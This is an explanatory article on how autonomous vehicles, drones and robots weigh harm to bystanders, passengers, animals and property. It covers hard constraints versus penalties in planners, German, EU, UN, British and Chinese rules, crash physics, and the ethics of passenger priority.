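# Protecting bystanders before the machine: safety priorities and no-collision rules for autonomous vehicles and robots

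## Whom can a moving machine hurt, and what does it mean to protect bystanders first?

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, driverless factory trucks, drones and humanoid robots move under software control through places where people walk, cycle and work, many of them with nobody aboard. Any of them can injure a person who never chose to use it, so lawmakers, engineers and researchers have had to decide how the machine should treat such people when it cannot protect everything at once. Protecting bystanders first means that the machine accepts delay, loss of cargo or damage to itself rather than injure a person outside it. Engineers can write this priority into the software as a rule that forbids collisions or as a penalty for each collision. The two approaches often produce the same behaviour, but a machine that uses penalties will accept a collision when something else outweighs the penalty.

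Bystanders are people outside the machine whom it may hurt, including pedestrians and the drivers of other cars. Vulnerable road users are bystanders without a vehicle body to protect them, such as people on foot, on bicycles or in wheelchairs. Occupants are the people the machine carries. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver.

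### What a crash can damage

Companies tend to speak of safety without distinguishing between people inside a vehicle and people outside it. John Krafcik, when he was chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, called safety the "overwhelming, number-one priority". In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) argued that such statements leave open whose safety comes first.

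A crash can damage at least five things:

- bystanders
- occupants
- animals
- other property, such as a parked car, a fence or a shop window
- machine integrity, meaning the undamaged state of the vehicle or robot itself

A safety objective can include or omit any of these, and software often lumps several together. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García et al., 2025) describes a drone that turns its camera image into a map of risk scores and looks for a low-risk spot to land. Grass scores 0, other vegetation scores 1, and pedestrians and vehicles both score 4. This is reasonable when grass is within reach, but if the only options are a person and a parked car, the scores don't favor the car.

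In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a designer who penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. They suggested splitting the collision penalty into harm to humans and animals, harm to outside objects, and repairs to the car, then dropping the repairs because the separate repair penalty already covers them. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each part.

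Animals get the least attention. Borenstein and colleagues leave them out for simplicity, though they acknowledge that animals raise serious ethical questions of their own. Adding animals to the list of those to protect also gives software one more category to misidentify. In one of the 20 test landings in *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), the drone's AI model mistook some pipes for birds and rejected an otherwise clear rooftop. It had already rejected other safe sites, and the system forced a landing when the model reached its limit of ten rounds.

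### Where the interests diverge

The order of protection matters only when protecting one thing means harming another. Usually there is no such conflict. A car that stops short of a pedestrian protects the pedestrian, the passenger, the pedestrian's dog and the car itself, and better sensors or a lower speed would help all of them.

Suppose a child runs in front of an empty robotaxi that is too close to stop and can avoid the child only by steering into a steel bollard. It should hit the bollard, which would damage only the bumper and perhaps a headlight. With a passenger in the back, the choice is less clear, but at low speed hitting the bollard is still better because the seat belt and the car's structure help protect the passenger.

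A delivery drone that loses power over a street festival can try for its landing pad and risk coming down in the crowd, or it can ditch in a pond and be lost. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) gives the order of priority for a NASA prototype: people on the ground, then property on the ground, then the vehicle.

A legged robot that has lost its balance has less than a second to react. *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*, by Goswami, Yun and colleagues, describes a controller that first checks what is nearby. If the space around the robot is empty, the robot falls in the way that damages it least. If a person or an object is within reach, it steps and shifts its limbs to fall elsewhere. In their trials, a small robot with dolls in three of the four sectors in front of it was pushed from behind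 and fell into the empty sector.

A human could decide any of these cases quickly. Isaac Asimov put the machine last in a 1942 short story, where his Third Law of Robotics lets a robot protect itself only if doing so conflicts with neither human safety nor human orders. This priority is hard to put into practice because the software must tell a child from a bollard, assign them different values, and act on the difference in time.

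Interests also diverge in settings chosen well before any emergency, even though nobody thinks of those settings as ranking one interest above another. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the federal investigators' preliminary report, quoted by Borenstein and colleagues, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". It relied on the human operator to step in, but the system had no way to alert them. The setting put steady driving ahead of a pedestrian's life, even if no one at Uber intended this.

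In July 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because cars had entered freeway construction zones and driven through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the zones, or to both. Part of the remedy was to give construction zones higher priority relative to other hazards.

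### Why the harm is lopsided

The kinetic energy of a moving body is half its mass times its speed squared. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, carries ½ × 2,000 × 13.9², or about 193,000 joules. Slowing to 30 km/h cuts its speed by two fifths but its energy by nearly two thirds, to about 69,000 joules. A 75-kilogram pedestrian at walking pace carries about 70 joules.

Most of the car's energy stays with the car, however, and its mass matters less than the formula suggests. If we assume, as a simplification, that the car and pedestrian move off together after the impact, conservation of momentum means that a car travelling at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h, while the pedestrian goes from a standstill to about 48 km/h almost at once. An occupant would feel less than light braking. If the car had half the mass, the pedestrian would still reach 46 or 47 km/h. *Vehicle height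 compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, gives vehicle weight no major role in pedestrian injuries because even a small car vastly outweighs a person. Speed still has its full effect. Under the same assumption, the energy that goes into crushing and breaking things is about 7,000 joules at 50 km/h and 2,500 at 30.

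Injury records show the same steep rise in harm with speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup struck a pedestrian, and weighted them to match the national mix of injuries. The risk of serious injury or death was 50% at an impact speed of 49 km/h, and the risk of death was 10% at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, their formula gives a risk of about 16% for serious injury or death and under 1% for death, with pedestrian age, pedestrian sex and vehicle height set to the sample averages.

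The risk of serious injury also depends on the height of the hood. As speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk climbs from 9% to 52% for a hood as high as a median car's, and from 11% to 91% for one as high as a median pickup's. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16, because a child's height changes where the hood strikes, so their curve gives no figure for a child in the bollard case.

Figures like these support mitigation, which means reducing the harm of a collision that the machine can no longer avoid. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company told the federal road-safety regulator that the injuries were minor, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits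 a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which leaves at most an eighth of the original kinetic energy. In Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, with about two thirds of the energy left. The regulator opened an investigation into the separate question of whether the car should have been more cautious in a school zone to begin with.

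### "Never hit anyone" and "lose 100 points"

The planner is the part of the software that compares possible next movements and selects one. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and someone might step out from behind it. The planner can keep the car's speed, which scores 10 points for progress but has a 2% chance of hitting a person, or slow down, which scores 7 points and, in this example, has no chance of hitting anyone.

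An instruction to "never hit anyone" gives this planner a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted action must meet, whatever the machine could gain by breaking it. The planner rules out keeping its speed before it counts any points, so it slows down even if progress is worth 10,000 points.

A rule that the car loses 100 points if it hits someone is a graded penalty, which other gains can outweigh. Keeping speed now scores 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 8 points, and slowing down scores 7, so the car keeps its speed even though the penalty is ten times what the whole manoeuvre is worth. Slowing down wins only if the penalty exceeds 150 points, which is the 3-point difference divided by the 2% chance. If the chance of a person stepping out is one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 3,000. Most dangers on the road are rare, and the rarer the danger, the larger the penalty a designer needs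 for the same caution.

A machine that learns is trained with a reward function, a formula that scores each step of a drive. Training adjusts the system to raise the expected total score. Engineers who build planners by hand more often add up penalties and minimise the total. Knox and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent except for the sign, so a mistake in one carries over to the other. One common mistake is to leave an outcome out of the formula, so that it has no effect on the score. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a fall controller for a humanoid robot that weights impacts on the robot's head and hands at 1,000 and impacts on its torso at 0.5. The controller receives input only from balance and joint sensors, so a person standing next to the robot cannot affect how it falls.

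Vehicles on public roads already use graded ratings, and an inaccurate rating can contribute to a collision. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole, hurting nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible, including the "low damage score" that the perception software had assigned to the pole.

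Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that non-negotiable requirements should be hard constraints. They write about deep learning in general, where a constraint rules out any solution that violates it, however well it scores otherwise. Their strongest argument for vehicles is that constraints improve accountability. Anyone can see when "never" becomes "at most once in a million kilometres". Cutting a penalty from 100 points to 80 also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and much of what a driving planner weighs is of that sort, such as comfort, energy use and punctuality.

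The hard constraint worked in the example because one option was perfectly safe. In real traffic, almost every movement has some chance of hitting someone, so "never hit anyone", read literally, could eliminate every option. A designer who wants the rule therefore has to define which collisions the car must avoid, what to assume about how other people move, and what the car should do when no option passes.

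The same choice arises again when someone scores the finished machine. A test can fail any drive that includes a collision, or it can subtract points and continue. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes calculate miles per collision from the crash reports that California requires, a measure that counts a scraped bollard and a dead pedestrian as one collision each. The test's rule need not match the machine's. If the test subtracts 100 points for hitting someone but rewards progress heavily, a car built never to hit anyone, which slows for every parked van, can score lower than a faster car that knocks down a cyclist.

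## What do laws and official rules say about who comes first?

Official rules for self-driving cars make protecting human life the first priority. They are less clear about whose life comes first when a passenger and a bystander are both in danger, and most do not rank animals or the car itself.

### Germany's commission and its law

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court. Its June 2017 report contains 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life top priority when a dangerous situation has become unavoidable, and it requires the software to accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. An empty robotaxi should therefore hit a bollard rather than a child. Rule 7 doesn't rank animals against property, so it doesn't settle whether a car should hit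 a dog or a parked van if it must hit one of them.

Rule 9 covers choices between people and prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Under its last sentence, which comes closest to putting bystanders first, people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. On one reading, which philosophers dispute, a robotaxi passenger helps to create the risk and a pedestrian on the pavement does not. The sentence gives less protection to someone in an oncoming car, who is a bystander to the robotaxi but also creates risks.

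The commission held in Rule 8 that a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for designers to standardise the answer in advance. In Rule 5, it asked them to keep cars out of such situations by making them drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

These rules had no legal force, but in July 2021 Germany made part of them law by adding section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle must damage one legally protected interest or another, the system has to consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk either way, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

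The legislators left out the sentence about uninvolved people. They also gave top priority only to human life, whereas the commission had said software must accept property damage to prevent any personal injury. Under the Act, the interest in avoiding a broken leg has to be weighed against the interest in avoiding a wrecked car. Preventing the injury should easily take priority, but the commission's rule required no weighing. The same section does contain one hard constraint, which requires the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop if it could continue only by breaking traffic law.

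### Four clauses in the European regulation

The European Union followed in August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs type approval, the official check a vehicle model must pass before its maker can sell it in the EU. It applies to fully automated vehicles that serve a set area or a fixed route, such as robotaxis and shuttles, and to cars that park themselves. Annex II lists what the ADS must be able to do, and four of its clauses relate to who is protected first.

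Clause 1.1.2(d) requires the automated driving system (ADS) to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". The clause is among the duties for ordinary driving, next to one on adapting to surrounding traffic and not disrupting its flow, so it applies to speed and following distance even when there is no emergency. Uber's braking setting in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg would be hard to defend under this clause.

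Clause 2.1.1.1 covers emergencies in which the car endangers someone whatever it does. It forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", in nearly the same words as the German Act. For example, a car may not use age as a reason to hit a pensioner instead of a child. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so the clause leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare two.

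Under clause 2.1.1.2, protecting human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting life inside it. This requires parity, not priority for people outside. Section 1e of the German Act has no equivalent. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a robotaxi carrying one passenger. If the car brakes in a straight line, the cyclist has a 10% risk of death and the passenger has none. If it swerves towards a wall, the cyclist's risk falls to 2% but the passenger's rises to 5%. A car that counts both lives equally should swerve, because the combined risk is 7% rather than 10%. A car that counted its passenger double would score the swerve at 12% and brake in a straight line, which the clause forbids.

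If the swerve gave the passenger a 9% risk, counting both people's risks equally would give a total of 11%, so the car would brake in a straight line and leave the cyclist with the 10% risk. Under a rule that put bystanders first, it would still swerve towards the wall. Adding up probabilities is only one way to apply the clause, since the regulation contains no formula. The clause also works in one direction only, so it doesn't stop a maker from ranking people outside the car above people inside, although clause 2.1.1 requires the car to minimise the risks to both.

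Under clause 2.1.2, vulnerability "should be taken into account" when the car avoids or mitigates a collision. This is the weakest of the four clauses, because the other three use "shall". It may also conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. A car can allow for a pedestrian's lack of physical protection without considering personal characteristics, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old because of age, which is a personal characteristic. The regulation has no rule for this case.

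None of these clauses assigns a priority to protecting the machine, animals or other people's property, although the regulation's definition of emergency operation mentions mitigating property damage. A maker can infer that people come before the car, because the duty to minimise risk names only occupants and other road users. The regulation sets no order among the car, animals and other property.

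The overall safety threshold also combines the risks to occupants and bystanders. The European Commission defined unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. A footnote gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. A shuttle that made its passengers much safer but pedestrians slightly less safe could meet both standards, and only the parity clause would rule it out.

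### Where the car must avoid and where it may only slow down

Annex III applies these principles to particular traffic situations. Some of its duties resemble hard constraints, while others require only that the car hit someone more slowly. These are the emergency duties away from motorways:

| What happens | What the ADS must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and no other vehicle has cut in | Avoid the collision |
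| A pedestrian crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h, and the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h | Avoid the collision |
| The pedestrian or cyclist crosses faster than that, and the car can no longer avoid them | Mitigation may replace avoidance, if the maker can show that this is safer |
| A road user cuts in and leaves the car enough time to brake | Avoid the collision |
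| A road user cuts in and leaves less time | Mitigation may replace avoidance, on the same condition |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Cut the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

The duty towards a pedestrian in plain view applies whether or not the pedestrian has right of way, and however late the person steps out. With the braking values that the regulation uses elsewhere, a car at 60 km/h needs about 1.6 seconds' warning to stop, and in that time someone walking at 5 km/h covers 2.3 metres. If someone standing one metre from the car's path might step into it, the car can rely on braking only at about 20 km/h or less. Read literally, the clause would make cars drive very slowly past anyone standing at the kerb. In practice, the test scenarios determine how late the pedestrian steps out, and the regulation suggests those of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test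 programme, as guidance.

A running child moves faster than 5 km/h, so the absolute duty does not apply. The maker may then let the car switch from avoiding a collision to mitigating it, but only after demonstrating that the switch improves the safety of "the vehicle occupants and the other road users". The regulation's example is favouring braking over another manoeuvre. This makes sense because a car that swerves can still hit the child at nearly full speed, or hit someone else, whereas braking reduces the speed of impact. If "and" means that the switch must make both groups safer, the maker could not use one that helped the child but slightly increased the risk to the passenger.

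For a hidden pedestrian, a car travelling at 50 km/h meets the requirement if it slows by 20 km/h and hits the person at 30 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, this reduces the risk of serious injury or death by about two thirds. But a fixed cut in speed is an odd measure of care. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica had slowed by at least 18 km/h, to under 6 mph. European rules did not apply to it, but to meet this one it would have had to slow to about 4.5 mph. A car that drove past the same parked SUV at 50 km/h and hit the child at 30 km/h would meet the requirement, even though its impact speed would be more than three times the Waymo's.

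Annex II partly makes up for this by requiring safe speeds and anticipatory behaviour, including anticipation of "obstructed vulnerable road users". But it does not specify a speed for such situations, so an approval authority has to judge whether driving at 50 km/h past a line of parked vans was safe.

Makers can also depart from the figures in the table, but they must document their own metrics and assumptions, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and support the case with data from vehicles in service. So even the duties phrased as absolute are closer to strong defaults.

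The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft's compliance tests concentrated on how the vehicle behaves towards other vehicles, which it said was not enough for a law that allows driverless vehicles into cities. This matters for the ranking because a duty to protect cyclists has little effect if few tests include them.

### Passengers who are standing up

A shuttle carrying standing passengers cannot brake hard without throwing them over. In ordinary driving, the regulation limits such vehicles to an acceleration or deceleration of 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of gravitational acceleration. It allows more in emergencies, and how much more depends on who is in the way.

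The rule for road users who cut in depends on the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before contact if everyone keeps their present speed and direction. Let *v* be the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other road user. Before the brakes act, the vehicle closes the gap by *vρ*, where *ρ* is the system's reaction time. While the braking force builds up over a time *τ*, the delay costs roughly another *vτ*/2. Full braking at a deceleration *β* then takes *v*²/(2*β*). Dividing the total distance by *v* gives the shortest time to collision at which braking alone still prevents contact:

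TTC = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

At a closing speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the regulation's threshold for a car whose passengers all wear seat belts is 1.41 seconds (1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15), or a gap of just under 20 metres. This assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up time of 0.3 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers and another vehicle cutting in, the deceleration is 2.4 m/s² and the build-up time 0.12 seconds, so the threshold rises to 3.05 seconds (2.89 + 0.10 + 0.06) and the gap to 42 metres.

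If a car cuts in two seconds ahead, a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid it, but the shuttle does not have to. If a cyclist cuts in, the regulation assumes that the shuttle brakes at 6 m/s² despite its standing passengers, and the threshold falls to 1.32 seconds. In each case, the vehicle must avoid the other road user only if they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

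These assumptions amount to a ranking. The shuttle may have to brake hard enough to make standing passengers fall if that protects a cyclist or a pedestrian, but it has no duty to do so for people in another car, whose bodywork protects them. It may still brake that hard for the car if the maker judges that safer. The duty to brake for cyclists and pedestrians is the clearest case among these emergency duties of occupants' interests giving way to those of vulnerable road users.

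### A stricter rule for car parks

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II or the wording of the emergency duties in Annex III, so the order of protection written in 2022 still stands. It added a separate annex for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

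Such a car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut into, cross or lie in the path ahead of it. This rule replaces the mixed duties in the table and has no exception for hidden pedestrians. The Commission wrote the new requirements before opening the mass market to these cars, which had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

An absolute duty of this kind effectively limits a car's speed. With the braking values for belted passengers, a car at 30 km/h needs nearly 8 metres to stop. If a child might step out from behind a pillar three metres ahead, the car can go no faster than about 17 km/h. In a car park this adds a few seconds to each trip. On a long street of parked vans the delay would be much longer, which may be one reason the Commission did not extend the rule to ordinary roads.

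Even here the maker has some control over what the rule means, because it specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object" used in several of the tests. This object is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Those tests cover a crawling toddler only if the maker specifies an object that small or the approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria, insists on it.

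### The United Nations rules of 2026

The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles are less specific. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel texts because countries belong to two different agreements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country can decide whether to use.

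Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members have disagreed. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty procedure for this regulation takes longer.

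Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the main provisions on collisions from the draft global technical regulation. The driving behaviour of the automated driving system (ADS) "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither provision includes a numerical requirement.

The UN texts' duty not to cause collisions is narrower than a duty to avoid them, because on its own it covers only collisions that the rule attributes to the machine. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red light, in plain view and at walking pace. The European regulation requires the car to avoid that person. If the car hit the pedestrian, the maker could argue under the UN duty that the pedestrian caused the collision. That argument might fail, because the UN texts also require the ADS to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant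 objects", according to Inside Global Tech.

The word "cause" has led to proposals to clarify it. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, would require makers to analyse the root cause of any collision during their real-world or confirmatory testing. If the automated driving system (ADS) contributed, the maker would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop using "collision" as the example of a failure to meet the requirements, because the ADS does not cause every collision and cannot avoid every one, for instance when someone suddenly appears from behind an obstruction. That is true, but it also means a pedestrian's death would not by itself be evidence that the car had broken the rules.

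The UN texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the maker uses to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Authorities review the case, audit the maker's safety management and monitor the vehicles' record in service. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts depend more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

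A fixed list of tests can cover only a small part of what happens on a road, and a maker can tune a car to pass it. A safety case is better in this respect because it has to cover the places where the car will actually drive. But it also moves much of the detail about bystanders' protection out of the law and into a company's file. Anyone can read in the European regulation that a car must slow by 20 km/h before hitting a hidden pedestrian. Under the UN approach, the corresponding figure is whatever the maker proposes and the authority accepts.

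The UN text will probably affect the United States indirectly. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The law requires those standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. The law firm Sidley predicted in March 2026 that the country "almost certainly will not" add the UN text to its regulations, but that the text might still influence American regulators and companies.

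### Whether an animal is a road user

In May 2026, a month before the vote, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, asked the UN's experts to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. One of its annexes lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts called the definition critical and asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they left the definition unchanged and agreed to discuss the question again in Brussels in July.

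If animals counted as road users, then under a rule that measures risk to "other road users", a deer might count the same as a cyclist unless the text gave it a separate weight. Whether to include insects is easier to settle, since the definition could cover only animals above a certain size, or those a driver would brake for.

Later proposals would amend the guidance document that accompanies the UN rules. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would interpret "other road user" as covering two groups. The first is people who use the road intentionally and know its rules. The second is sentient beings that may be in a vehicle's path but can't be expected to respond predictably to signals or traffic rules, "such as children and animals". A manufacturer's safety case would have to address both groups. Of two other proposals on GlobalAutoRegs, one would add animals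 and children to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including those underneath the vehicle, and the other would add animals to the examples of driving situations and test scenarios.

The proposals group children with animals because both are unpredictable, which doesn't imply that the two matter equally. A maker could adopt all three proposals and still follow the German commission in sparing a person rather than an animal. The proposals would mainly affect the far more common case in which no person is in danger and the car only has to notice a dog and brake.

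European law currently does little for animals outside the car. The 2022 regulation lists them as examples of things an automated driving system may meet, either standing in the lane or moving into it. The accompanying list of suitable responses covers pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, but not animals. The 2026 amendment protects some animals inside the car by requiring that valet-parking systems not meant to carry occupants be unable to operate with a person or an animal aboard.

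### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is less specific than the European regulation. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Great Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. Neither aim ranks bystanders against occupants. If driverless cars saved 100 car passengers a year and killed ten more cyclists, the roads would be safer overall. The Act leaves the government to decide in the statement whether such a result is acceptable.

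China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines on 23 July 2025, with different norms for different types of driving automation, according to Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*. They prioritise human life, including people inside and outside the vehicle, according to Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*. When an accident is unavoidable, the system should actively look for ways to minimise harm. This is close to the European position, but mentioning both groups is weaker than forbidding a car to favour one of them.

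China has since published a binding standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under it, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and must pose no unreasonable risk to other road users, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN's experts that the national rule was based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

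If the legal text matches that summary, the standard covers risk to bystanders separately, so a car that endangered pedestrians unreasonably would fail however safe it was for its passengers. Neither the British aims nor the European definition of unreasonable risk guarantees this. Makers must also have their cars tested by third parties in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. The standard does not apply to automatic parking, the one use for which the EU requires a car to avoid every collision in its path.

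## Do passengers count with the machine or with the bystanders?

A rule that puts the machine last is simple when the machine is empty. When someone is aboard, a crash that wrecks the car may also injure or kill them, so sacrificing the machine can mean sacrificing the passenger. Nobody in this debate seriously values a passenger as little as the machine, but people disagree about whether a passenger's life should count for less than a bystander's, the same, or more.

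A planner that uses damage to the car as a stand-in for harm to its occupants will sometimes endanger a pedestrian to protect the bodywork. Scraping along a barrier at 30 km/h may ruin two doors and hurt nobody, while hitting a wall and stopping suddenly may cost little more in repairs but break someone's neck. The planner therefore needs a separate estimate of what each manoeuvre would do to the people inside.

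### Did the passenger accept the risk?

The argument for putting bystanders first is that passengers chose to travel by car and benefit from the trip, while pedestrians get nothing from it and were never asked for their consent. The German ethics commission's sentence about uninvolved people follows the same reasoning.

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander note that self-driving cars can shift risk from one group to another even while total deaths fall, which raises the question of whether the people who face more risk have agreed to it. They also point out that informed consent requires an accurate idea of the risk, and that road users never explicitly consented to human drivers either.

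Consent is a weak reason to count passengers with the machine. A child in the back seat didn't choose to take the risk. An adult who books a robotaxi accepts the ordinary risks of travel, but hasn't agreed that the car may drive them into a wall. And if taking a risk weakens a person's claim to protection, then a pedestrian who runs across against the signal has a weaker claim too. The argument that passengers benefit from the trip is stronger, since it applies even to the child, although a pedestrian may also benefit if the van is delivering their parcel.

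### Counting every life once

On the second view, only the number of people and the size of their risks matter, not whether they are inside or outside the car. One argument for this view is based on what people would want if they didn't know where they would be. Suppose a car can save either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven has a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car protects the passenger, and a 1 in 11 chance if it protects the pedestrians.

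Counting every life equally often favours bystanders anyway, because a car shields the people in it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. If the rider is in more danger, a car that counts both lives equally should hit the wall, as should a car that puts bystanders first. The two rules can differ when hitting the wall would endanger the passenger more than a collision would endanger the rider, as it may at higher speeds, or when the car carries several people.

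If one person on each side faces the same risk, counting them equally doesn't settle what the car should do, so it needs a further rule. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, make this point about choices between, for example, a man and a woman. Participants could choose which person to save, or they could have the car choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or stay on course. Most preferred impartiality, and staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it.

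The result comes from dilemmas about age, gender and social status, so it would be a mistake to apply it to choices between passengers and pedestrians. The bystander in danger is usually in the car's path, so a rule of staying on course will usually favor the passenger, even if it is neutral between two pedestrians.

### The carrier's duty and the buyer's veto

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, bluntly stated the third view. He said that if a car can be sure of preventing only one death, it should "save the one in the car". Borenstein and colleagues object that a car will always have better data about its passengers than about anyone outside, and that the passengers are also the company's customers. A maker that reasons this way could keep improving protection inside the car and neglect everyone else. A planner can also account for uncertainty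 without giving passengers priority. If it estimates a 50% chance that swerving will save the cyclist, it can halve the expected benefit of swerving.

A better argument is that designers owe passengers a special duty, because someone who gets into a driverless car gives up the steering and the brakes and depends entirely on whoever designed it. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that a passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to be partial to her and her family. Most people would forgive a father for protecting his own children first. But such duties have limits. A bus driver owes the passengers a great deal and still may not drive along a crowded pavement to spare them a crash. A special duty might reasonably settle a tie, or a near tie, in the passenger's favour, but it is much harder to see how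 it could justify killing several people outside to save one inside.

There is also a commercial argument for putting passengers first, which doesn't depend on whether they deserve it. If people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves and causing fatal crashes. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years, or 10,000 a year, compared with a more cautious policy. If a passenger-first rule caused 50 additional deaths a year, an illustrative figure, delaying the cars by one year would cause as many deaths as 200 years of the rule.

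The arithmetic is persuasive only if buyers would stay away and can choose between rules. They would have no such choice if the law required every maker to use the same rule.

### Grading the claims

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory offers a way to combine these views. Under this theory, everyone near the car, including its passenger, has a claim on how the car behaves. The strength of the claim depends on how badly that person would be hurt. Each person also has a valence, a second weight that reflects how much protection the public thinks their kind of road user should get. If the car can't avoid a collision, it responds to the strongest claim.

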